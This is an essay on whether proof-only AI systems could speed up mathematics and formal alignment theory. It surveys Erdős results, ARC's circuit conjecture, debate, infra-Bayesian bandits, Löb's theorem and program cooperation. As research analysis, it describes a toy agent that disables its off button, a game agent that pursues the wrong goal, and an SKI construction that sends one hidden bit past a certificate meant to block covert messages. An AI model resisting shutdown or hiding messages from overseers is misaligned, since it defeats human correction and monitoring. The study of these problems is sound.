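The Erdős problems are over a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, solved problem 728 with a public chatbot. They had found that the model made little progress on problems it recognized as open, so they led it to treat the problem as easier. A proof-only system would not have this disadvantage, because it would not learn from human writing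 about which problems are considered hard.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ = 0.014 works. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a special system around it to search for proofs.

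The argument replaced the number system behind Erdős's own grid construction with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that field already knew the necessary theorems but were surprised that they applied to points in the plane. Reading widely clearly helped, but algebraic number theory is mathematics rather than world knowledge, and a proof-only system could have learned it from a sufficiently large formal library.

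The August results suggest the same conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. One result concerned quantum parallel repetition, or how quickly the chance of winning falls when two players play many copies of a game at once. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version in 2016, as saying that Astra's proof starts where his paper left off and gets further with techniques that were probably known to specialists in other fields.

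Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved five of the same ten problems within a day. Levent Alpöge, who had earlier used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, gave it the problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable may still have benefited because the problems were already known to be within reach, since an OpenAI researcher said that Astra had failed on other major problems.

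Proving things directly in Lean was still hard for general models in September. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs a budget of $300 each per problem to prove or disprove 68 open Erdős conjectures in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent). Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, so a low score is unsurprising. The test is useful here because its statements are already formal, so a proof-only system could take it under the same conditions.

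Prose may help because it lets a model plan. A sentence such as "replace the Gaussian integers with a richer number field" can stand for thousands of formal steps, and a prover that works only one step at a time can't plan this way. But plans can also be written in a formal language. Lean accepts a proof with marked gaps, so a proof-only system could state ten unproved lemmas, check that they imply the theorem, and then try to prove each one. It is unclear whether such a system would choose good lemmas.

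### Taste or computing power

Mathematicians call the ability to choose well "taste", and one explanation for the success of general models is that they learn it from prose. Papers and lectures include at least some of the failed attempts and the reasons for trying a particular method, while a formal library contains the finished proofs without either.

Gangloff offers some evidence that mathematical taste is reflected in formal mathematics as well as in prose. In his study of theorems that people had singled out, features known once a theorem is proved identified these theorems as well as a language model acting as judge did. The features require no prose, whereas the model was presumably trained on a great deal of writing about mathematics. Combining the two worked better, so that training did add something. Gangloff also needed human choices to learn how to weight the features, and recognising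 a good theorem is easier than thinking of one.

Learners that start from axioms may be weaker than general models simply because they have had fewer resources. Companies put their computing power into general models because they can sell them for many purposes, and nobody has given an axiom-based learner anything like the resources behind GPT-6 Astra. The geometry experiment supports this explanation, since the advantage of pre-training disappeared with more training. But that experiment had an endless supply of relevant data, which a prover for general mathematics lacks. Its network was also pre-trained on mathematics rather than ordinary text, so the experiment can't show whether world knowledge helps.

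To separate these explanations, researchers could train three networks of the same size with the same total computing power. Network F would see only formal statements and proofs, without comments or meaningful names. Network M would also read mathematical prose, and network W would read ordinary text as well. All three would then go through AlphaProof's fourth step with the same formal problems. Let S(C) be the share of new Lean problems that a network solves after training with computing power C. Then

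```
gain from mathematical prose = S_M(C) − S_F(C)
gain from ordinary text      = S_W(C) − S_M(C)
```

The important measurement is how these gains change as C grows. If they shrink towards zero while many problems remain unsolved, the text just saves computing power, and the companies' choice of general models explains much of the record. If they stay large or grow, the text supplies something that more search doesn't replace. The test problems need to range from school competitions to open conjectures, because if all three networks scored zero on Erdős problems, there would be no gains to measure. A fourth network that starts from axioms alone could show how much F depends on human choices of definitions and problems.

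A small version looks affordable. *NanoProof* released its tools, and machine-written libraries such as the one from *AutoformBot* could supply formal mathematics from dozens of textbooks. It could mislead, however, because a gap between small networks might close at a scale only a few companies can afford.

On the existing evidence, strong mathematics seems less likely to depend on ordinary text than on mathematical writing, because the theorems behind the unit distance and parallel repetition results all came from mathematics. If M kept up with W while F fell behind, the practical choice would be a prover given only mathematical writing, much like the agent that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. That writing would still reveal that mathematicians exist, since papers name colleagues, universities and funders. Developers could remove the names and acknowledgements, but it would be harder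 to show that the prover had too little information to plan against anyone.

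## Which problems in alignment theory are stated formally

A proof-only system can start on a problem once someone has written it in a language like Lean with only the proof missing (Lean marks the gap with the keyword `sorry`). Some open problems in alignment theory are already in this form or close to it. Others combine exact mathematics with a term that nobody has defined, and a few are lists of examples that a good definition would have to fit.

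### A conjecture about circuits

When an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it, according to what Fields medallist Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect someone to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of what trained neural networks do, and its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about circuits.

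The circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits. They are reversible, which means that every gate, and so the whole circuit, sends different inputs to different outputs. A circuit C has what may be called the no-hit property if

```
NoHit(C):  no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros
```

For n = 4 the circuit has 12 bits, and 2⁸ = 256 inputs end in four zeros. If their outputs were random, each would end in four zeros with probability 1/16, so the expected number that do so would be 16. If the outputs were also independent, the chance that none did would be (15/16)²⁵⁶, or about 7 in 100 million. Because the circuit is reversible, no two inputs can share an output, which lowers the chance to about 4 in 100 million. As n grows, the chance shrinks roughly as e to the power −2ⁿ.

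Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that this structure has a short description. More exactly, there is a verification algorithm V that receives a circuit C and a string of advice, and runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the size of its input). It meets two conditions:

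1. If C has the no-hit property, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

Without the second condition, V could accept everything. ARC defines a random circuit as n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and computes one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

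The 99 percent condition is much weaker than the standard for a proof checker, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then have no effect on whether the output ends in zeros. With n = 4, there are only 16 separate chances for an output to end in zeros instead of 256, and the chance that none does rises to about 36 percent. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and it may be unable to tell these from the ones that don't, so ARC expects it to accept because of this structure alone.

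If V never accepted a circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a proof, and this would settle the famous question of whether NP equals coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. "Does C have the no-hit property?" is in coNP, since a single input that hits proves the answer is no.

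Deciding whether a circuit has the no-hit property is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit D with one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks x, y and z and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the no-hit property exactly when D never outputs 1. A V that made no mistakes would therefore show that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC's conjecture could easily be true even if NP ≠ coNP. ARC's footnote on this hardness result has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable", an error that an attempt to prove the result in Lean would have exposed.

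Nobody has disproved the conjecture. If NP = coNP, there is a V that accepts exactly the circuits with the no-hit property, and these almost certainly make up far less than 1 percent of circuits, so the conjecture holds. A disproof would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP, which would settle the best-known open problem in computer science. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of set theory probably can't prove it, because those axioms can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

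A prover given this conjecture might therefore search forever, although the statement is nearly complete. It could do more with a particular candidate for V, by looking for circuits that have the property for a reason V can't detect. ARC thinks finding a V that very likely works is realistic, even if nobody can prove that it works.

ARC took several attempts to find the statement. An early version concerned circuits with one output bit that always output 1. V could handle those by trying a few inputs, without any advice. Common kinds of random circuit also tend to give the same output every time, so there was no coincidence to explain. ARC would revise the current version if somebody found a similar trick. If the current version turned out to be false for a deeper reason, ARC might change its research direction, because its work on heuristic arguments about trained networks assumes that such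 coincidences have explanations.

### What an honest debater can afford

Part of the debate problem can also be stated exactly in complexity theory. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, and the judge can check only one step. Each AI states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If they agree, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the disagreement to a single step, which the judge checks. The honest AI only has to run the computation, so winning takes little more work than answering the question.

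The open question is how far this extends to arguments that the honest debater can't rerun, such as the obfuscated arguments that Barnes found. Suppose the dishonest debater has a computing budget T. For which kinds of question are there rules of debate, and a constant k, such that

```
some honest debater with budget Tᵏ makes the judge right
with probability ≥ 1 − ε against every dishonest debater with budget T?
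```

The halving method achieves this with ε = 0 for computations that fit within the honest side's budget. For arguments that rest on trained judgment, someone must first define mathematically what it means for a debater to know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. The rest of the setting is easier to formalise. When Irving announced his Lean proof of a debate theorem in 2023, he wrote that the basic setting was in place for later results.

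Other questions about debate sound more precise than they are. *Learning Theory*, a list of problems that the UK's AI Security Institute wants people to work on, asks whether some critical learning rate guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. To state this in Lean, someone would have to specify what kind of network the debaters are, how training changes them and how the judge makes mistakes. Each choice gives a different statement to prove, some of which may be false.

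### Regret when a hypothesis leaves things out

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda produces problems with much less of this vagueness. They build on the multi-armed bandit, a simple model of learning by trial and error. In each round an agent chooses one of several "arms" and receives a reward between −1 and 1. Its regret over N rounds is

```
regret = N × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward)
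```

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, N, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews the standard results. With 10 arms and a million rounds, a simple algorithm keeps regret below about 94,000, and no algorithm can guarantee less than about 316. The simple algorithm chooses the arm whose reward could plausibly be the highest, so the agent either does well or learns more about an arm it had overestimated.

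Guarantees like these usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob playing a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. So if Alice does well with a strategy inside H, Bob may need one outside it, and then Alice's assumption about Bob is false.

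Infra-Bayesianism, the framework that Kosoy uses, deals with this by letting hypotheses leave things out. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis h gives a set of them, called a credal set, and says only that the truth lies somewhere in the set. (The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members.) The agent judges each action x by the worst distribution in its set:

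```
v(x) = the lowest expected reward of x over all distributions in h(x)
V    = the highest v(x) over all actions x
regret over T rounds = T × V − (expected total reward)
```

Suppose arm A pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, which an adversary chooses each round. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise they pay nothing. In the worst case A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5, so V = 0.5. The agent doesn't know these numbers at first. If it plays A for 1,000 rounds and the adversary always chooses 0.3, the regret is 200. If the adversary always chooses 0.9, the regret is −400. The agent only has to do as well as someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will choose.

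A hypothesis can leave much unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that give a recommended action for each state, partly constrain its consequences, and place no constraint on what follows from other actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a first implementation of infra-Bayesian agents, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The implemented agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment with uncertainty that probabilities don't capture.

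Kosoy showed in 2024 that, with unlimited computing time, regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T for a large class of these problems. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which the rewards and constraints are linear. A simpler version of it repeats each arm for n rounds to average out the noise, and its regret is n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, n = 10,000 makes both terms 10,000, while the full version's regret is on the order of √T, or 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small extensions of the special case are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them probably doesn't exist.

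UK AISI's list includes a more ambitious goal from the same agenda. The goal is to design a language of hypotheses, favouring simple ones, in which a computer can find the best plan and calculate the regret in time polynomial in the length of the description. The hope is that guarantees would then apply to AI systems of the size companies build. The formal statement is incomplete because it doesn't specify how much of the world the language must be able to describe, so a language that could describe only two environments would satisfy it.

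### An exact question about prediction

One of Kosoy's open questions has no such loophole. A predictor sees a sequence one letter at a time and guesses the next letter. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes, since someone who knew the sequence would make none. It should make few mistakes on any sequence with a short description, and the question depends on how one measures the description.

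Kosoy's measure counts the parts of a program that interleaves words. The operation "zip" takes one letter from each word in turn and stops at the first missing letter, so zip(abc, AB, 1234) = aA1bB2c. A zipline program applies zip repeatedly and can reuse any word it has already made. Zipping 0 with itself gives 00, zipping that with itself gives 0000, and nine such steps give 512 zeros. Nine more steps, starting from 1, give 512 ones, and zipping the two results gives 0101… with 1,024 letters. This program has 19 zips with two inputs each, so its size is 38. The zipline complexity Z(x) of a word x is the size of the smallest program whose output begins with x.

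With standards of efficiency from *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), the question becomes:

```
Is there a predictor that makes at most (Z(x) + 1) × polylog(n) mistakes
on every word x of length n, and runs in time polynomial in n?
```

Here polylog(n) means some fixed power of the logarithm of n. Every term has a definition, so someone could give this problem to a prover now.

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) ruled out the most obvious way to get a "yes". Kosoy already had a fast predictor with a good guarantee in terms of a different measure, which is based on describing a word by copying earlier letters at regular intervals. She had proved that this measure exceeds zipline complexity by a factor of at most about n^(1/3) for a word of n letters, and asked whether that bound was the best possible. If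 the factor had been polylogarithmic, her predictor would have answered the main question. Mayer proved that the correct exponent is 1/4, which lowers the bound for a word of a trillion letters from about 10,000 to about 1,000. Some words come close to the new bound, so a solution needs another predictor or a different analysis of Kosoy's.

AI agents running on Claude and GPT models found Mayer's constructions and proofs and wrote the Lean version. Mayer chose the questions and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The result doesn't bring anyone much closer to an aligned AI, and answering the main question wouldn't do so directly either. Kosoy wants predictors of this kind as practical substitutes for ideal ones that no computer could run.

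### Trusting a successor

An agent that can build a better version of itself needs some reason to trust the new version. Part of this problem is exact, because a theorem from 1955 prevents the most natural solution. Write □φ for "the sentence φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic" (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Löb's theorem, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it, is

```
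if PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ
```

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in PA that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It would like to know in advance that anything the successor proves safe is safe. If φ is "action a is safe", that means proving □φ → φ for every action a the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to do all of the successor's reasoning itself, which building a successor was meant to avoid.

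The agent can check any proof the successor shows it, so the difficulty is only in trusting proofs it hasn't yet seen. One remedy is to give the first agent stronger axioms by adding □φ → φ to PA for every φ. This agent can trust a successor that uses PA alone, but the successor can't trust another like itself. Five layers of such assumptions, each about the system below it, allow a chain of only five trusted successors.

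Another remedy is to settle for high confidence. Levine describes logical induction as a market in mathematical sentences. The prices act as probabilities, and no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. An agent could then be 99 percent sure of its successor without a proof. But if each generation carries an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the probability that all have gone well falls below one half at the 69th. Löb's theorem doesn't determine how confident the agent should be, or which of the successor's conclusions it should be confident about. Researchers have to decide both before they can prove theorems about "a trustworthy successor".

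### Switching an agent off

Parts of corrigibility are also easy to state formally. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for a day's work and none if people switch it off, and people are about to press the off button. The agent loses 1 point if it disables the button, so it does that and finishes with 9. The designers could give it points for being switched off. If they give it 12, it presses the button itself. If they give it exactly 10, it has no reason to prevent or cause the press. It also has no reason to keep the button working, and would dismantle the button if reusing the parts saved a tenth of a point.

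Within a small model like this, a prover could check any proposed rule, or show that two requirements are incompatible. The requirement that the agent not manipulate people is much harder to formalise. An honest progress report and a frightening lie can change the probability that people press the button by the same amount, but a definition has to permit the report and forbid the lie.

A definition can also look complete and still be wrong. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked a mailing list for open problems, and Quinn Dougherty replied with a draft certificate that programs hide no messages. The certificate is for SKI, a programming language with only three basic symbols. Two programs pass if they have the same meaning, number of symbols and number of steps, and if both or neither have an unused input. Dougherty called these notes unsatisfying because they lacked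 an example of an ordinary message that could come through.

It isn't hard to construct a message that passes the test, at least if the symbols are counted together. In SKI, K takes two inputs, returns the first and discards the second, so the programs K S K and K S S both return S in one step. Both pass because they have three symbols and an unused input, but an AI that chooses between them can send one bit through the last symbol. Lean would accept the definition, and a prover could use it to certify thousands of such pairs.

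### Problems that consist mostly of examples

The question of what "if" should mean for a program that is certain to do something else has even less of a definition. Löb's theorem shows how badly the ordinary logical "if" can fail. An agent may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it reasons by proof. Let φ be the sentence

```
(the agent takes the five → it gets 5) and (the agent takes the ten → it gets 0)
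```

An agent that wants money and believes what it can prove should take the five if φ has a proof. Suppose the agent follows that rule and takes the ten otherwise. If φ has a proof, the agent takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true because its condition, that the agent takes the ten, is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves φ, so the agent takes the five instead of the ten.

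Theorists want a definition of "if" under which taking the ten leads to 10. Causal models provide one for physical events. Levine explains that an intervention replaces the mechanism behind one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. A smoke machine can fill a room with smoke without starting a fire, because the arrow in the model runs from fire to smoke. Mathematical facts have no such arrows between them. If a program's output had been different, the output of an exact copy would presumably have been different too. It is less clear whether the same is true of another program that always gives the same answers by a different method. Researchers can collect cases that a definition must handle correctly, but a prover could satisfy any finite list with a lookup table that fails on the next case.

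The problem of matching concepts between minds is stated somewhat more formally. Researchers want to know when a concept inside an AI, such as its concept of harm, corresponds to a human one. Levine asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that people can't express.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents gives a partial answer. A latent is something a model uses but nobody observes directly, like the bias of a loaded die. Once you know the bias, the early rolls don't help you predict the later ones any further, and you can work out the bias from a long series of rolls even if a few are missing. Under conditions like these, the latents of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other, at least approximately. Sam Eisenstat's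 theory of condensation, now part of Resolution's research, approaches the same question from probability.

These results apply to models that make the same predictions, but a superhuman AI would predict many things better than people do. It is also far from obvious that harm resembles the bias of a die. A prover could extend the theorems to models whose predictions only roughly agree, but it couldn't use the theorems to determine which concepts people need the AI to share.

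### Two hundred pages of problems in one night

AI has recently begun to write the problems as well. One night in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety while the mathematician Lionel Levine slept. Levine asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant. Those that passed became the starting list for Math for AI Safety (MAIS), a public repository. Levine's survey, published in September, presents eight problems for mathematicians with no experience in the field.

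One of the problems concerns Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The problem is to determine how much longer the shortest proof of φ can be than a proof that □φ implies φ. While checking this problem, Sol unexpectedly found a gap in Critch's published proof and suggested a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

Another of the eight problems is close to a practical worry because, unlike most of the exact problems in alignment theory, it is about a trained system pursuing the wrong goal, though the system is very small. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of going to the coin. In Levine's version, the level is one-dimensional, the agent is a two-layer network, and the coin is moved at random in a fraction ε of the training episodes.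 The problem is to find the probability, over the network's random starting weights, that the trained agent still goes right when the coin is elsewhere. The answer is unknown even when ε = 0 and the network has a width of two.

Six of the eight problems ask the solver to determine something, such as a probability, a number of experiments or the conditions under which a method works. A kernel can't grade answers to such questions. If asked for the probability that the network goes right, a prover could restate the definition of that probability and prove that the two are equal. Somebody has to propose a formula first, or specify which kinds of formula count as an answer.

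Only one of the eight is mainly a yes-or-no question. It concerns small networks that add numbers modulo p, as on a clock with p hours. Reverse-engineering has shown that such networks often do this with waves. One can also write down exact solutions in which each neuron uses a single frequency. Levine asks whether all the simplest exact solutions near one of these, by a geometric measure of simplicity, have the same form. The first interesting case, with p = 5 and nine hidden neurons, may be within reach of computer algebra. For the remaining problem, about networks that learn in stages, the solver must find the right definition before proving anything with it.

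Levine's collection shows that AI can produce well-stated problems quickly when the surrounding mathematics already exists. Its eight problems draw on game theory, probability, algebra and geometry, where the basic terms have settled meanings. None involves defining corrigibility or the missing "if".

### What Lean already contains

Lean's coverage has a similar pattern. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a formalisation of reinforcement learning theory as well as work on statistical learning theory. Mayer's files define zipline complexity and the copying measure, and prove everything in the paper except some comparisons that rely on other people's results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises in Lean a theory of programs that cooperate after proving things about each other's code. Where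 an outcome depends on the unknown length of some proof, the paper's theorem states that dependence. The paper also includes a version of Critch's corrected theorem. Levine points readers to Mario Brčić's AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs relevant to the field and verdicts on attempts at the MAIS problems.

Fewer formal statements are available for the older ideas of agent foundations. The proposal on Manifund listed logical induction, Wentworth's work and quantilizers, which pick at random from their better options instead of always taking the best one, as candidates. These ideas are already defined on paper, so formalizing them would mostly take labour.

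The same proposal also addresses concepts that don't have a definition yet. Lean allows `sorry` in place of a definition as well as a proof, and the mathematician would leave some definitions blank if the other statements in the file determined their meaning well enough. A theorist could list the properties that corrigibility ought to have and leave its definition blank. A prover could then look for a definition with all of those properties, or prove that none exists. An impossibility proof would be safer to rely on, because a definition found this way might satisfy the list in a way nobody intended.

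## Whether proofs or definitions hold alignment theory back

Yudkowsky thinks alignment theory is held back mostly because no one has thought of the right statements. Kosoy thinks faster proofs would lead to better statements sooner. Finished parts of the theory offer some evidence, because we can look at which step was hard. One example is a result about two programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

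### Cooperation from Löb's theorem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. Programs that can read each other's code can avoid this outcome. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will get 2 against a copy and never lose to a defector. But it will defect against a program that behaves identically and has one extra space in its code.

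FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It is less obvious whether two FairBots cooperate with each other, since each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) settled the question with Löb's theorem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □A means that A has a proof in PA.

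```
1.  □A → B   and   □B → A          by the definition of FairBot
2.  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)       a proof of both gives a proof of each
3.  □(A and B) → (A and B)         from 1 and 2
4.  A and B                        from 3, by Löb's theorem
```

PA can prove the first three lines. Löb's theorem turns a proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ, and here φ is "A and B". So the proofs the two FairBots search for exist, and both cooperate.

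A computer can decide many matches like this one. The method covers programs whose choices depend only on which statements about their opponent's behaviour have proofs, and it amounts to working in rounds. In round 0, count every statement as proved. In each later round, count a statement as proved only if it was true in all earlier rounds. When the choices stop changing, they are the real ones. This is what FairBot does:

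| FairBot's opponent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| A program that always defects | cooperates | defects | defects |

Proving the result was easy once somebody had thought of FairBot. Löb published his theorem in 1955, and by 1988 J. V. Howard had described a program that cooperates with its exact copies. A strong prover could have derived FairBot's cooperation at any time in the next two decades, but nobody had posed the question. This history supports the view of Yudkowsky, who was one of the paper's six authors.

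The next step in the same paper seems to support Kosoy's view more. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it misses a chance to get 3. To cooperate, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof may use PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot had to use PA alone for both proofs, it would defect against itself. This is easy to miss when writing the definition, but the method of rounds shows it immediately.

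### When the proof was missing

FairBot isn't a practical program, because its search may never end. Barasz and colleagues asserted that versions with a limit on proof length would behave the same way if the limit was high enough. Andrew Critch supplied a suitable version of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Critch writes in the acknowledgements that Paul Christiano's belief that some such result should exist strongly influenced the decision to look for it. So the researchers knew roughly which theorem they wanted and had to find a statement and proof that worked. This was hard enough that Critch's proof contained the gap GPT-5.6 Sol found in 2026.

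Another open problem in this area, stated exactly in 2022, was what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they play each other. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit of k symbols on the proofs it considers. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the same limit, that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other. If the proof system treats the two actions alike, the swap also turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot can't be the lone cooperator, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

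Part of the solution was a definition, so a missing proof doesn't fully explain the delay. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. One of its axioms is that the two actions are the numbers 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. The result holds for that system. A prover that coded one particular action as 0 and the other as 1 could not have used the symmetry.

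Another part of the same theory is held back by a missing proof. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that defects only if its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. That program searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, fails, and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, within k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols failed. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem in logic, which is how many symbols their system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians know that the answer is at least n^ε for some ε above zero, but not whether about n symbols are enough. Every term here has a definition, so the sceptics' complaint about alignment theory doesn't apply.

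### Definitions that made later proofs short

Logical induction, from MIRI, uses a market in mathematical sentences, where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. No trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits in this market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) calls a reasoner whose probabilities work like these prices a logical inductor.

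Suppose shares in "this program halts" and "this program never halts" both stay at 40 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar. Traders can't exploit a logical inductor this way forever on sentence after sentence, so its probabilities for a claim and its negation must approach a total of 1. The traders' computing time must also be limited, because traders with unlimited time would work out the answers first and could exploit any computable set of prices.

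*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account, derives many other properties from this one criterion. A logical inductor learns to predict patterns in which statements are true, often long before it could check them, and it comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The criterion would be worthless if nothing met it, so the researchers also had to construct an algorithm that does, which took substantial proof work. But a prover given only the list of desired properties would have had no reason to base a definition on a stock market. Defenders of this kind of research say its purpose was to understand what good reasoning is, not to verify that a particular system reasons well, and if they are right, the definition was most of the result.

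Good definitions can also make theorems easier to prove for years afterwards. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks whether an ideal predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", when the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal predictor, can fail at this. Kusum uses a family of predictors based on a definition from 2015, the reflective oracle, which lets programs query the behaviour of programs like themselves. Using a computable rule to change some forecasts of the best predictor in this family gives another predictor in the family.

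The proof compares the best predictor with a rival that follows the rule on even bits and copies the best predictor's forecasts on odd bits. The argument is short because the family already contains this rival, and the best predictor can't do much worse than any member of the family. If the rule takes 50 bits to describe, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less only about 50 times, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

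*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) is a similar case. Announcing a 90 percent chance of a bank run may cause one, while announcing a 5 percent chance may prevent it. Either forecast could turn out accurate, so an AI rewarded for accuracy could steer events by choosing between them. The paper has the AI give a set of probabilities instead of one, and defines what it means for a set to be self-consistent. It then uses lattice theory, an established branch of algebra, to pick out one such set. The paper proves that this set always exists, is never empty, and reduces to an ordinary forecast when the announcement has no effect.

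These examples are a biased sample because theorists publish the definitions that worked and don't record the ones they abandoned because a proof was too hard. Even so, the definition was the harder step more often than the proof, and the exceptions come from one small area that already had good definitions.

### What strong provers have changed

Yudkowsky's dialogue used the Riemann hypothesis as its example of a question whose answer wouldn't save the world. AI reached that level of mathematics in 2026, so the year is a first test of his argument. That August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded that AI had probably accelerated mathematics, though this was hard to measure. It counted three results achieved with AI that year on problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. None of the three concerned AI alignment.

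AI has also proved results that alignment theorists wanted. The clearest case is Mayer's answer to a precise question that Kosoy had already asked about two measures of complexity. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the paper and reviewed each other's work across two model families, while Mayer designed the workflow and chose which results to keep. This is close to the division of labour Kosoy wanted, except that the agents were general models.

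Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Claude's Opus and Fable models to write most of about 159,000 lines of Lean in roughly two months. People designed the definitions and statements. The team also reports using AI to check mathematical arguments, but not to propose hypotheses or set the research direction. The work settled several of the problems listed in 2022 and refuted one published example. Few people would have written 159,000 lines by hand to be sure of such results, so part of the AI's contribution was making the work worth starting. Yudkowsky's estimate that MIRI would have gained a week or a month omits this benefit because it covers only proofs that researchers were already trying to find.

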